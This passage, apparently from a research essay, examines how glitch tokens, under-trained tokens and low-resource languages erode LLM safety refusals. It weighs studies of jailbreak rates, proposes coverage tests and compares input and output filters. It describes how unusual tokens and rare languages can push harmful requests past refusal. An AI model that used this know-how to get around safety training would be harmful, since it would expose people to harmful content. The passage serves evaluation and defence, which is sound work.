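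However, few of these glitch tokens were under-trained. Land and Bartolo confirmed 53 under-trained tokens in a closely related version of Mistral-7B and 462 in Llama 3 70B, while Tang and colleagues' lists contain 6,240 tokens for Mistral and 15,878 for Llama. If the older counts carry over, under-trained tokens made up about 1 percent of Mistral's sample and 3 percent of Llama's. Even if all of them had led to unsafe answers, they would explain only about 1 of Mistral's 31 percentage points and 3 of Llama's 17.

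The experiment is therefore weak evidence about under-trained tokens specifically. It suggests that many poorly handled tokens can affect refusal, including tokens that training did cover. One possible explanation is that some requests barely score high enough to be refused, and a slightly abnormal vector pushes them below the threshold. The results for GlitchEdit fit this explanation. It repairs fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner but prevents almost twice as many unsafe answers, perhaps because it moves each token's vector towards those of normal tokens, whether or not the model can then spell the token.

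Tang and colleagues could test this explanation with their existing data. If only abnormal vectors matter, tokens whose only problem is that the model miscounts their letters should lead to few unsafe answers. Inserting random normal tokens would be another useful control, because any irrelevant string might distract a model.

### A much higher rate in an earlier study

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, by Tang and colleagues, reports an average unsafe rate of 96.36 percent, which GlitchEdit reduced to 2.87 percent. The abstract doesn't specify which requests or tokens these figures cover, but it says the researchers set out to exploit glitch tokens, so the higher rate probably describes deliberate attacks. The GlitchPatch experiment drew its tokens at random, so its 23.4 percent figure is closer to the effect of a typical glitch token.

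GlitchEdit removed 97 percent of the unsafe answers in the first study and 62 percent in the second. The second study had a much lower unsafe rate before GlitchEdit but a higher one afterward (8.8 percent). The studies' models, tokens or requests evidently differed too much for their rates to be combined.

### Three failures that one rate can mix

An unusual input can cause a model to fail in three ways:

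- It may lose understanding and misread the request.
- It may lose its assistant behaviour and continue the user's text, as Opus 5 did.
- It may lose refusal, which means that it understands the request, behaves as an assistant and gives harmful help.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in a language it barely knows. It misreads 60 and answers them with something irrelevant. It understands the other 40, refuses 30 and gives harmful help with 10. Three reasonable measures then give very different results:

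| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers that are not refusals | 70% |
| Answers that give harmful help | 10% |
| Refusals among the requests it understood | 75% |

Ivanova's compliance rates use the first measure, so some of the 92 percent for Tajik may be irrelevant or garbled answers. For Belarusian, Ivanova reports a compliance rate of 24 percent, while 16 percent of requests obtained harmful content. Neuwinger and colleagues used the second measure, so Olmo 3.1's failures are better evidence of lost refusal. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly warns that tests in little-known languages often confuse unsafe answers with basic grammatical failure.

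The remedy depends on which failure occurred. A model that misreads a language needs more pretraining text in that language, and a model that continues the user's message needs a wider range of conversations in post-training. Only the third failure calls for more or better safety examples.

Researchers can separate the three by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one in the same language and form. If the model answers the harmless request sensibly, it understands this kind of input and still behaves as an assistant, so an unsafe answer to the harmful request suggests that refusal was lost. Such pairs are hard to make. In Neuwinger and colleagues' study, human experts agreed with 91 percent of the labels for harmful prompts but only 65 percent of those for harmless ones.

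Nobody has published such pairs for glitch tokens. The questions about neighbouring words suggest that the models could still read most of the surrounding text, so lost understanding is probably not the main cause of the 23.4 percent. But those questions used different sentences, so this evidence is indirect.

### What a coverage test would have to sample

A coverage test of safety training would measure refusal on inputs chosen for their distance from the safety data. The first step is to find out what those data contain. Developers who count tokens in their pretraining corpus, as in *Reversible Foundations*, could do the same for their safety data in minutes. The two counts would divide the vocabulary into groups:

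| | Occurs in the safety data | Missing from the safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Common in pretraining | The model should refuse reliably | Tests whether refusal generalizes |
| Rare or absent in pretraining | Unlikely to matter | Tests the effect of a poorly learned token |

The top right group is probably by far the larger of the two groups missing from the safety data. It is also more important, because the model has learned what these tokens mean and can use them in an answer.

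The test should vary more than tokens. It should sample languages more heavily the less training text they have, instead of choosing the ones with the most speakers. It should include topics specific to a culture, because a model may not recognise a local extremist group or slur. It should also include ordinary text split into tokens in unusual ways, and place requests in different settings, such as chats with and without a system prompt, long documents and tool output. Each harmful request would need two controls, a similar harmless request and a version of the harmful request in ordinary English.

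Nobody can test every combination, so testing can only put a statistical limit on the failure rate. If a random sample of *n* requests from one group contains no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The testing tool garak has an optional test that tries only 100 potential glitch tokens to save time, and a longer version. Finding no failures on 100 random tokens would still allow a failure rate of about 3 percent. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 requests per group with no failures. This limit applies only to requests like those in the sample. A malicious user looks for the worst input, which a random sample will usually miss, so a developer should report results for the worst group as well as the average.

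Olmo would be a good model to start with because its refusals clearly weaken when prompts are translated, and Ettinger and colleagues openly document its post-training data. Researchers could count the languages in its safety examples and check whether the model fails most in the missing languages. If it does, they could add examples in half of those languages and see whether refusal also improves in the other half. The examples could come from Neuwinger and colleagues, who turned 2,500 English prompts into more than a million harmful and harmless variants in 44 languages. They report that training on these variants made models safer outside English and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

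### What input filters add

A filter can check a request before the model answers it. Filters work best against under-trained tokens, because a vocabulary is finite and the model's developer can list these tokens in advance. Land and Bartolo suggest removing them from the input. Replacing them with well-trained tokens, as GlitchPatch does, is usually better than rejecting the request, because rejecting every request that contains one would turn away many harmless users. By Tang and colleagues' broad definition, 1.9 percent of ordinary benchmark questions contain a glitch token, and 7.6 percent of the programming problems do.

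No such list exists for languages or unusual combinations of normal tokens. Rejecting languages that are rare in training data would also be unfair to their speakers, and Yoruba alone has about 47 million. A developer could instead translate each request into English, which safety training covers well, and check the translation. This check is only as reliable as the translation, which tends to be worst for those same rare languages.

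Many filters are language models with their own vocabularies and gaps in training coverage. Tang and colleagues report in their earlier study that glitch tokens also affect moderation systems. A filter with a different tokenizer is less likely to have the same under-trained tokens as the model it protects, but both may lack training text in the same languages.

Aziz and colleagues built a filter that reads the model's internal vectors instead of the text. It uses the harmfulness signal to classify each request, then strengthens or weakens the model's tendency to refuse. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, the models refused harmful requests at a rate 54.5 percentage points higher than harmless ones in low-resource languages. The study's other figures imply a gap of about 34 points without any filter. Two earlier methods of the same kind reached 33.6 and 6.8 points, so neither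 improved on the unmodified models. The new filter needs access to the weights, and it cannot help where the internal signal is too weak.

Developers can also check the model's answer. Whatever the input looked like, a harmful answer is useful only if a person or program can read it, so it will mostly use well-trained tokens in a language the model writes well. An output filter therefore has a smaller coverage problem than an input filter, though it has to run on every answer and can still miss harmful content in languages it handles poorly.
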